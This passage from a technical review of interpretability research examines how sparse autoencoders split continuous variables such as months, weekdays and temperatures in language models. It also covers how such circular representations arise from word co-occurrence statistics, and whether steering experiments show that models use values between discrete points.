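so the latent covers an angle of arccos(b/r) on either side of its direction. The arc gets wider as the variable gets stronger. Take twelve latents that each cover 30 degrees on either side at r = 1, which requires b = 0.87. At r = 2, each covers 64 degrees on either side, and four or five are active at once. Below r = 0.87, none is active at all.

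The arc's width stays constant across strengths only if the threshold is zero, and the arc is then half the circle. Four latents with zero thresholds, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point at every strength, which would explain why the SAEs stopped at four. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart are enough for the decoder, but with only two active at a time, each latent's activity would have to change slope abruptly at its own direction, which a linear encoder with a threshold can't compute.

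If this explanation is right, tiling should survive small variations in strength. When strength varies by 10% either way, each of the twelve latents covers between 16 and 38 degrees on either side, which leaves no gaps. Whether tiling survives in a real network would then depend on how much the strength of one variable varies there, which Michaud and colleagues did not measure. The explanation does not apply to TopK, which they did not test, because strength barely affects how a TopK encoder ranks its latents.

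### A benchmark with known manifolds

It is hard to tell whether an SAE has split up a variable in a real network or the network had already split it. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial activations built from 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same typical size. Each sample was the sum of points on four randomly chosen manifolds, with almost no noise.

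They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, between 3 and 25 of them active at a time. They then tested how well each manifold could be reconstructed from a group of about as many latents as its embedding dimension. Reconstruction was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the same latents represented several unrelated manifolds. With many more, redundant latents were active at each point, the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues also report in Llama.

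This is the most direct evidence that SAE training can cause fragmentation, because the manifolds were continuous by construction and no language model had divided them up first. It also shows that the circle calculation is incomplete. A TopK SAE gains nothing from extra latents once it can span a circle, but it incurs no penalty for using them either. When K is larger than the activation requires, extra latents can fill the remaining active slots.

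Too small a K causes a different problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves, for a simplified TopK SAE, that if some inputs have more than K active features, a dictionary with one correct latent per feature is not a local minimum of the expected error. When the latent for one feature misses the top K, another latent can reduce the error by tilting slightly toward the missing feature, so the loss rewards mixing unrelated features.

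The peak at four is probably a compromise and not full compact capture. The average embedding dimension in the benchmark is about 2.6, so four manifolds occupy ten to eleven directions, more than four active latents can span. By another measure in the same paper, the best K was higher, with patterns of joint activity separating the manifolds most cleanly at about 8 to 16 active latents.

The benchmark is also easier than a real network in that its 48 embedding dimensions add up to 126, just under the 128 available, and its 512 latents are about twice the number needed to give each end of every axis its own latent. A language model has many more features to represent, and nobody can count them in advance to choose K.

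#### When recovery is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues also proved a theorem about when compact capture must succeed. Suppose that a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, and that k of the dictionary's directions span it. Let μ, the dictionary's coherence, be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most λ, an idealized sparse decoder captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. The idealized decoder replaces the SAE's encoder with a greedy search that adds one direction at a time. The condition on μ ensures that the search picks the right group.

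For a plane, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3. Eight evenly spaced directions on a circle are 45 degrees apart, so neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.71. A dictionary that tiles the circle this way therefore violates the condition.

Any dictionary with three or more directions in the plane also violates the theorem's condition, because at least two of them must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.5 or more. An SAE needs at least three latents to reconstruct a circle centered on zero, so the theorem can't cover this case, even though three or four latents would be compact by any ordinary standard. Capture may still succeed when the condition is violated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right group, because it assumes that the dictionary already contains one.

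### What an encoder can pick out

The benchmark used only TopK, but the choice of encoder also affects how an SAE divides a manifold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design assumes a particular geometry and finds only the concepts that fit it. They examine the region of activation space where each latent is active.

With a ReLU or a learned threshold, the region where a latent is active ends at a flat boundary, so the latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If the months lie on a circle, a straight line can separate March from the rest, but it cannot also separate a weak March from a strong February or April. TopK's wedge-shaped regions handle differences in strength better, but TopK activates the same number of latents for every input, however many dimensions the concept has.

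Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters close to zero, where no straight line could separate any of them from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point in a cluster and on no other points. Latents from SAEs with a ReLU or a learned threshold reached 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one.

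One experiment used five synthetic clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

SpaDE is an SAE that replaces weighted sums with distances to stored points and makes the activities add up to 1. For each of the two-dimensional clusters, one latent scored 1. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched parts of speech perfectly. But each latent is designed to cover the region around its stored point, so SpaDE normally represents a curve by tiling it with several latents.

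Bhalla and colleagues identified another drawback. If an activation combines a temperature with a month, a stored point near it represents the combination, so the SAE would need separate latents for cold March days, warm March days and so on. They proved that stored points that cover the combinations can't also lie close to the separate curves, provided the curves lie in perpendicular subspaces and do not pass near zero. In Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance in activations, compared with 84% or more for the ordinary designs.

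Hindupur and colleagues used clusters that never occur together, not curves, so their experiments don't show that an ordinary SAE loses a continuous variable completely. But the experiments make it unlikely that the boundaries between latents come only from the network. The weekday maps from Llama are further evidence of this, because TopK and L1 divided the same space into differently shaped regions.

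### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents of several SAEs by how often each was active. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequency fell with an exponent of −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They take this to imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

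That step looks wrong because the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. The model assumes a positive α, but frequencies that fall this slowly would favor the harmless regime for any β. This is only weak evidence, because tiling itself distorts the curve by splitting one frequent feature into many less frequent latents.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly, by measuring how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbor's. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had near-duplicates, though some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their neighbor. In the one SAE they examined closely, all of these neighbors were dead (never active in over 250 million tokens). Many of the latents with dead neighbors responded to single digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile some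 manifold there before some of the latents died. In InceptionV1, a larger share of latents had very similar neighbors, but these may be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

A cosine similarity of 0.97 is also a strict threshold. Neighboring latents spaced evenly on a circle reach it only when there are at least 26 of them, and neighbors among twelve month latents would have a similarity of 0.87. On a sphere in eight dimensions, even 10,000 latents could all have pairwise similarities below 0.97. The test would therefore miss moderate tiling of simple variables and heavy tiling of the high-dimensional manifolds most likely to crowd out other features.

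Zaher and colleagues studied how error changes with dictionary size across all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In layers where the activations curved more, a larger dictionary reduced the error less. In blocks of layers left out of the fit, curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the rate of improvement better than network depth did. This suggests that geometry limits real SAEs, but the measurements describe each layer's activations as a whole, so they don't show how many latents went to any one variable. Most layers also had SAEs of only two sizes, and the larger ones had different amounts of training.

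A technique from Leask and colleagues could help fill this gap. They insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent probably repeats something the smaller SAE already represents, and it works better as a replacement for the old latents than as an addition. The larger GPT-2 SAEs had latents of both kinds. If larger SAEs used most of their extra latents to represent manifolds, the share of latents that add a new feature should shrink as dictionaries grow.

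Researchers could test the allocation model's predictions for a single variable by counting latents. In the pathological regime, a dictionary ten times as large should have about ten times as many latents for a frequent variable. In the other regime, the number should grow as N^γ. For a circle with α = 0.5 and β = 2, this is the square root of N, so a dictionary ten times as large should have about three times as many latents. If variation in strength stops the tiling, the number should stop growing at about twice the embedding dimension.

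In the few existing counts, the number of latents per variable doesn't grow in proportion to dictionary size. The number of weekday latents in GPT-2 rose from one to ten while the dictionary grew by a factor of 128. That is close to square-root growth, but there are only seven weekdays to split. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges of character counts in dictionaries of different sizes, which fits a plateau better.

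A stronger test would train one SAE design at many widths, with matched training, and count the latents that represent a variable that doesn't divide into a few named values. Repeating the test with different values of K, and with prompts that vary the variable's strength, would show whether the sparsity budget or the encoder's threshold determines how many latents the variable is split into.

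## Whether language itself contains continuous variables

The artificial manifolds used to test SAEs were designed to be continuous. Text consists of separate words, and the months appear in it as twelve distinct names. Yet language models represent the months in rings. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these rings from how often words appear near one another.

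### From word counts to a circle

The derivation starts with word embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one for each word, that an algorithm such as word2vec learns only from which words occur close together. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j share a window of text. The matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

has a zero where two words meet as often as chance would predict, and a positive entry where they meet more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec approximately looks for vectors whose inner products match M. With d dimensions, the best it can do is to keep the d leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M is a list with one number per word that M only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A word's coordinate in each dimension is its entry in one eigenvector times the square root of the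 eigenvalue's size.

Now take only the rows and columns for the months, and suppose that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January then relates to March as June does to August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. The entry for months i and j is C(i − j), counted around the year, so each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant. Multiplying it by a wave with n cycles a year gives

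Σⱼ C(i − j)·cos(30°·n·j) = [Σₐ C(a)·cos(30°·n·a)]·cos(30°·n·i).

The result is the same wave multiplied by the number in square brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. If the waves with one cycle a year have the largest eigenvalue, the first two coordinates of each month are the cosine and sine of its date, and the months lie on a circle in calendar order.

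Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. How often two months co-occurred depended mainly on the interval between them, and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The main exception was how often a month occurs near itself. The embeddings formed the predicted circle, except that "May", which is also a verb, was out of place. The months also formed a circle in Gemma 2 2B, where "May" was less displaced when the prompt made clear that the word meant a month.

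### The size of the ripples

The waves with more cycles bend the circle. Measure time so that a year is two units long, and let the co-occurrence kernel C fall off as e^(−interval/σ), adding up the contributions of earlier and later years. The variance along each wave with n cycles is then proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

With σ = 1, co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over six months. The formula gives 0.184 for the first harmonic (n = 1), 0.049 for the second and 0.022 for the third, so the second has about a quarter of the first's variance and the third about an eighth. The formula assumes that a year has infinitely many points, but an exact version for twelve months gives slightly larger ripples.

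| Cycles per year | Variance relative to the first harmonic, continuous year | Same, twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The second harmonic completes two cycles a year, so January and July have the same position in it. In three dimensions, it bends the ring into a saddle. This could explain the bend that Modell and colleagues found in Mistral's rings, and perhaps the ripples in the character-count curve of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

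The ripples also push neighboring months apart, as Olah suspected. If every month has length one and σ = 1, January is 0.98 from February and 1.72 from July. On a plain circle these distances are 0.52 and 2, and in the on/off encoding, where the twelve months have perpendicular directions, both are 1.41. The predicted arrangement lies between these two. As σ approaches zero, all the months become equally far apart. Even when σ is large, the second harmonic has a quarter of the first's variance, so an exponential kernel never produces a plain circle.

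For σ = 1, the plane of the circle holds only 61% of the months' variance, and reaching 90% takes seven dimensions. If activations in Llama are similar, some of the extra latents that Bhalla and colleagues counted were reconstructing real geometry. These percentages are rough because the error in how often each month occurs near itself adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which preserves their order but changes their ratios. Karkada and colleagues also report that their theory usually mispredicts the absolute size of the waves but fits their relative sizes well.

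Data on the twelve months can't show that the underlying variable is continuous. Seven numbers, one for each interval from zero to six months, determine the matrix, and twelve overlapping topics could produce the same seven numbers. A finer test treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The embeddings of the 365 dates followed the predicted curves, so the statistics vary smoothly down to about a day.

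### Lines and surfaces

Years don't wrap around, so their matrix isn't circulant. For an exponential kernel, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. With σ = 1, the second component has 43% of the first's variance and the third has 20%. The first component rises through most of the time period, while the second is highest in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting one against the other gives an open horseshoe.

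The embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 matched this shape, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years aren't interchangeable with others, which breaks the symmetry. Gemma 2 2B's tokenizer splits years into single digits, which gave years with the same last digit similar activations. The theory doesn't predict this similarity, which resembles the last-digit latents that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

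Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous US states as an example of a surface. They assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states aren't evenly spaced. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma. The match is looser than for the calendar. The researchers chose the exponential function's parameters by eye and left out Gemma's largest component, which reflected whether a state's name has two tokens.

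### Why a linear probe can read a date

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, showed that linear probes can read continuous variables from language models. They gave Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and historical figures, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each name. For the largest model, the linear probes predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.91 and year of death with an R² of 0.84. Small neural networks used as probes did slightly better on location, at 0.93, and also scored 0.84 on year of death.

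A linear probe only takes a weighted sum, so it may seem odd that it can read a position on a bent curve. But a position x between −1 and 1 is itself a sum of waves:

x = (2/π)·(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

An accurate linear probe does not show that the model stores dates along a straight line, because a weighted sum of sine waves can also approximate the date x. If each wave is a coordinate of the embedding, the probe only has to learn the weights. One sine wave recovers 61% of the variance in x, three recover 83%, and ten recover 94%. These figures are for a cycle, where the probe has to reproduce the jump from the end of December to the start of January.

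Recovering a map from a model's activations with probes doesn't show that the model stores a continuous variable. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. If a model had a separate on/off feature for each country, the probes could weight each feature by its country's latitude and longitude. They would then put every place at the center of its country, and the map would exist only in the probes' weights.

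Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes with one country left out at a time. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, where chance is 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong place. Leaving out a century of historical figures made little difference. Separate features for each country or century can't explain these results, since the probe would have learned no weight for the missing one's feature. But Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence, because a hierarchy of on/off features with other boundaries could also explain it. They conjectured that models represent places on a mesh of reference points at several scales, which would be a kind of tiling.

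Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the same two datasets with fixed vectors learned from Wikipedia, one per article. The vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.82. Much of the information a probe recovers from a language model is therefore available from word associations alone, as one would expect from Karkada and colleagues' theory.

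However, most of this information is coarse. Guessing the average position of each place's country gives an R² of at least 0.96, higher than any of the models reached. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. After Barenholtz removed everything that country membership could linearly predict, a new probe on the remainder explained almost none of the overall variance, but it still ordered places within countries with correlations of about 0.55, so some finer geographic information is present. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average. Good decoding of places is therefore weaker evidence of a continuous variable than the smooth curve of 365 dates.

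### Removing the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on co-occurrence between months, as the derivation suggests. They replaced the count for every pair of months with the value expected by chance, so that M was zero for all of these pairs, and then computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000-word vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original statistics that had been deleted.

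The information came from other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". In a smaller test, the months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, again without any co-occurrences between months. With the hundred most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very good. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead put the months in the wrong order.

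To explain this, the researchers model the time of year t as a hidden variable. Word i has a preferred time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The symmetry, which was an assumption before, now follows from the hidden variable and holds for every seasonal word. With N such words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, while deleting the months changes only 144 entries. If there were a thousand seasonal words, that would be 144 entries in a million. The leading eigenvectors hardly move, and each month keeps its place because of its relations to all the other words.

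This robustness depends on compression. In the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the deleted entries too. Karkada and colleagues also ran the test only on word embeddings, not on a language model trained on altered text.

#### Seasons together with on/off attributes

Real words differ in more than their season. An extended model therefore gives each word a time of year and several binary attributes, such as singular or plural, each coded as +1 or −1. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), which M closely approximates, is

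K′(tᵢ − tⱼ) + A + Σᵣ βᵣaᵢᵣaⱼᵣ.

Here K′ is log(1 + K), A is a constant, aᵢᵣ is word i's value for attribute r, and βᵣ is the strength of that attribute. Some eigenvectors are waves over the calendar that don't vary with the attributes, and the rest are directions, one for each attribute, that don't vary with the calendar. A word's embedding is then a point on the calendar's curve, plus or minus a step along each attribute's direction.

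This closely resembles the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues use, in which curves and single directions occupy perpendicular subspaces. Simple word-pair counts can therefore favor both kinds of feature at once. However, the model leaves out presence, because it gives every word a season when most real words have none.

### The same circle from on/off features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a circle of months in data where every feature is on or off. Each sample records only which of 10,000 words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. They trained an autoencoder to compress this list f into m numbers and rebuild it:

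f̂ = ReLU(WᵀW f + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one word. The network has the same form as the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, who mostly used independent features. When features are independent, any overlap between their directions is noise for the ReLU to remove. Elhage and colleagues also noticed that correlated features sometimes merged, which reminded them of principal component analysis.

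Overlap becomes useful when words are correlated. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, so a passage that contains "December" gets a higher reconstructed value for "Christmas", which is often correct. If every month appears in the passage, their contributions nearly cancel. With m = 1,000, the directions for the months formed a circle, and a purely linear decoder could recover the months with an R² of 0.98.

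The arrangement also depends on the number of dimensions, m, available to the network. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs like those in the original toy model, and with twelve, each had its own perpendicular direction. On the Wikipedia data, too, the months became nearly perpendicular as m grew, but the Roman numerals from I to X were still arranged in order. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favored sharing dimensions, because giving every feature its own direction takes a total squared weight of about one per feature, while sharing m dimensions takes only m.

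When data is continuous, a continuous representation takes up less of a network's capacity, but a network with enough capacity doesn't have to use one. The same statistics can therefore lead to a circle in one network and twelve separate directions in another.

Circles can also arise without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition and on the relative positions of US cities, such as whether one lies northwest of another. No pair of inputs appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not produce any structure. The addition network still learned a circle, and probes could read the cities' coordinates from the other network, with an R² of 0.98 on cities left out of the probes' training. Accuracy on the city task fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

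Prieto and colleagues call these features value-coding because a linear readout gives a number, such as a longitude. They call a feature presence-coding when a linear classifier can detect whether something, such as a particular word, is present. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether the geometry follows the correlations in the data. This test works for their cities, but months in a language model could fit either category, because they co-occur cyclically and a circle also helps with calendar arithmetic.

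### Many sparse causes, few dense variables

In Karkada and colleagues' model, the hidden variable is continuous and the words are discrete signs of it. A commenter in an online forum debate about SAEs argues the reverse, that the data may have many sparse causes, which a network summarizes in a few variables that are almost always active.

The comment describes a network that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws the animal from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find latents for giraffes and elephants, and a larger one might find a latent for fat giraffes. These latents reflect which animals people ask for, but the drawing depends only on the fifty numbers. Given the right numbers, the second half could draw a unicorn even if the training data contained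 none.

The calendar in text could also consist of many separate events, such as frosts, harvests, elections and school terms, each absent from most text. A network might summarize these events with a few coordinates for the season. Counts of word pairs can't rule this out, because the matrix would be almost the same if the average over the continuous time t were replaced by a sum over many separate events spread through the year, each with its own vocabulary.

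A reply in the same debate points out that a language model does many unrelated things, of which drawing animals would be only one. The fifty numbers are all in use while it draws but irrelevant the rest of the time, so they are dense within that task and sparse across tasks, much like the blocks in Fel and colleagues' derivation. A network could also use both descriptions. One part might look up facts about elephants, while another uses furriness to predict whether someone's allergies will flare up.

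The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that activations can also carry structure the network never uses. For example, if a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve but the network processes them independently, the curve will show up in the activations even though nothing the network computes depends on it. GPT-2's ring of months may be partly unused structure of this kind, since the model can barely do calendar arithmetic.

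Even when a network uses a curve, the statistics don't determine how finely the network divides it. In another example from the post, a network reads a curve in ten dimensions through 100 sparse directions, packed closely where small differences matter and loosely elsewhere. An SAE might cover the same curve with 500 latents that match few of those directions. Word counts could predict the curve correctly in both cases, but researchers have to examine what later layers do with points along the curve to find the network's 100 directions.

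## Whether the network uses the values in between

Researchers average a network's activations for each weekday and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages. A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, so the fit is no evidence about the activations between them. The network might use those activations to represent times between one day and the next, or it might have seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between.

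Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, would count the stretches as meaningful if ordinary inputs produce activations there and those activations affect the network's behavior as intermediate values would. For example, a point halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday should act like midnight, rather than the network treating every point as Tuesday up to some boundary and as Wednesday beyond it. A smooth change in the output does not show this, because the output changes continuously as the activation moves along any path.

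### Steering through temperatures and colors

Bhalla and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B through variables with many more values than the day of the week. For temperature, they took 150 prompts of the form "Today it's 72 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and recorded the activations at layer 19. They divided the temperatures into five to ten equal ranges, averaged the activations in each range, and placed five to ten evenly spaced points between neighboring averages. To steer to one of these points, they took a prompt near the middle of the scale and added the difference between the point and the overall average to its activations. The model then continued the sentence after "which is", and they recorded the probabilities it assigned to seven words from "freezing" to "burning".

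They did the same for color with about 900 hex codes, the six-character codes computers use for colors, and tracked seven color names. In both cases the probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

These variables suit the test better than weekdays, because real temperatures and shades lie between the averages. But Bhalla and colleagues present the result only as curves, without a score for how evenly the output changed. They also don't report comparing a steered activation with the activation for a real temperature at the same point. The seven-word scale is coarse, and a model that stored temperature in seven bands could also shift gradually from "chilly" to "nice" as the activation crossed a boundary.

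### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) scored their results in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. At layer 28 of 32, they recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

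They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two outputs p and q is

√(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

The model gives most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to the days next to it, so the outputs form a ring too. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, and did so better than straight-line distances between the activations. For letters and ages, some of this match is automatic because distances along an open curve add up from one value to the next. If two curves pass through the same values in the same order, their distances will correlate unless the steps are very uneven.

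Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the activation at the last token with each of 50 points on a path from one average to another. Along the curve, the answer passed through the neighboring days in order. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbors, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. They scored each path by adding up the distances between its outputs and the output curve.

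| Answers | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, straight line | Straying from the output curve, steering along the curve | Same, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The steering comparison is somewhat biased toward the curve because the researchers intervened differently in the two cases. When steering along the curve, they changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of each question's activation. When steering along the straight line, they replaced the whole activation.

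They also worked backward from the output curve, searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and did not use the activation curve, but its result was closer to that curve than the line was. For weekdays, the match had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the line. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24. This is good evidence that the bend in the activations matters for the output.

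Steering is weaker evidence about the values in between. A smooth transition can't show by itself that intermediate values exist, because steering also gives smooth transitions when there are no intermediate values. Steering from letter to letter gave smooth, ordered transitions, although nothing lies between C and D in the alphabet. The same happened in a task where the researchers assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a 5-by-5 grid, and the model had to learn the layout from a long random walk. Moving along the fitted surface changed the row without changing the column, although the grid has no positions between its points.

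One of their experiments did use a variable with real intermediate values, the position of a car. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which the car tries to climb out of a valley. Ordinary frames produce points all along the curve. When the researchers steered along the curve from one position to another, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguously placed and then jumped to its destination. This experiment meets both of Gupta and colleagues' conditions, but its network had only 64 numbers in its activation and one scene to learn.

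*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure of straight-line steering in language models, where the steered variable was the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers steered from a mean of 300 toward 700. When the model's predictions reached a mean of 500, they were far more spread out than they should have been, because the straight path had left the curve on which the model represents the mean.

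### Seven regions around the circle

At layer 28, few layers remain to process a steered activation, so moving it toward Wednesday almost directly raises the probability of the word "Wednesday". Gupta and colleagues suspected that this explained the smooth result and steered at layer 2 instead.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that as one gradually moves the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's, the output barely changes within a region, then changes quickly at a boundary. These regions develop during training, and prompts with different meanings tend to fall in different ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect is stronger when more layers separate the change from the measurement.

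Gupta and colleagues used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each in seven versions, one per day. They fitted a ring through the seven average activations and moved the weekday's activation around it in equal steps. Then they measured the effect on the output and on the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. Both changed little near each day and rapidly between days, and this contrast grew from layer to layer. They found the same pattern with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions when they steered the weekday token at layer 2, but steering the last token at layer 28 gave a smooth curve again.

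Next, they calculated how sensitive the layer 28 activation is to small changes at layer 2, using the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each number in the later activation responds to each number in the earlier one. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures sensitivity to changes in any direction. They calculated it at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from the center. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outward from each day like the spokes of a wheel.

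The table gives the sensitivity between days as a multiple of the sensitivity at the days.

| Model | All directions | Along the ring | Toward or away from the center | A random direction off the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of the contrast is along the ring. In Llama and Mistral, this is strong evidence that the response changes in steps. But sensitivity in all directions is only 12% higher between days in Llama and hardly differs in GPT-2 XL, so it is less clear that the network treats the whole area between days as unfamiliar.

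The steps might arise only because the day names are separate words the model can output. When Gupta and colleagues removed these words from the output, the effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 other tokens showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the weekday words strengthen the effect but don't fully explain it.

Alternatively, the fitted ring may miss the real path. If the true curve from Tuesday to Wednesday bends more than the fitted one, the halfway point would be an unnatural activation even if the representation is continuous. Gupta and colleagues accept this possibility but respond that people who steer with fitted curves would have the same problem. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity has not yet been proven to indicate a natural activation. Tests with real inputs avoid both problems.

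### Inputs that should fall between two days

The most obvious value between Tuesday and Wednesday is a time of day. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very late on Tuesday" shift the activation toward Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues instead used exact times, in sentences of the form "It was 7pm on Tuesday", for 22 hours of the day and all seven days of the week.

The first principal component tracked the hour, the second and third formed the ring of weekdays, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. The rest went in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but it moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if the ring represented time continuously, a time just before midnight should be about half that distance, or 22 to 30 degrees, from the middle of the day. Phrases unrelated to time,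 such as "very rainy", shifted weekdays about as much as the times did.

To find out whether the model uses these small shifts, the researchers gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", using 12 sentence openings and all seven days. They calculated the average hour it predicted, counting 625 ways to write a time. Steering halfway to the next day, which would be twelve hours if the ring encoded time, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push off the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite push moved it 1.8 hours earlier. Changes of this size at the weekday token can affect the predicted hour, but moving around the ring had almost no effect.

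A point between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which day it is. The smooth changes in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues reported would fit this explanation. Gupta and colleagues tested it with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", using five levels of preference between the two days. They read the activation at each sentence's final period.

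When a sentence left an even choice between two days, the activations stayed close to the direction of one of them, at a radius 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence made one day certain. If the model had instead averaged the vectors for, say, Monday and Wednesday, the result on an evenly spaced ring would point toward Tuesday, at 62% of the radius. As the sentence made the other day more likely, most activations were in that day's direction and moved outward again. An average over all the sentences could still fall between the days, but only because it mixed two clusters.

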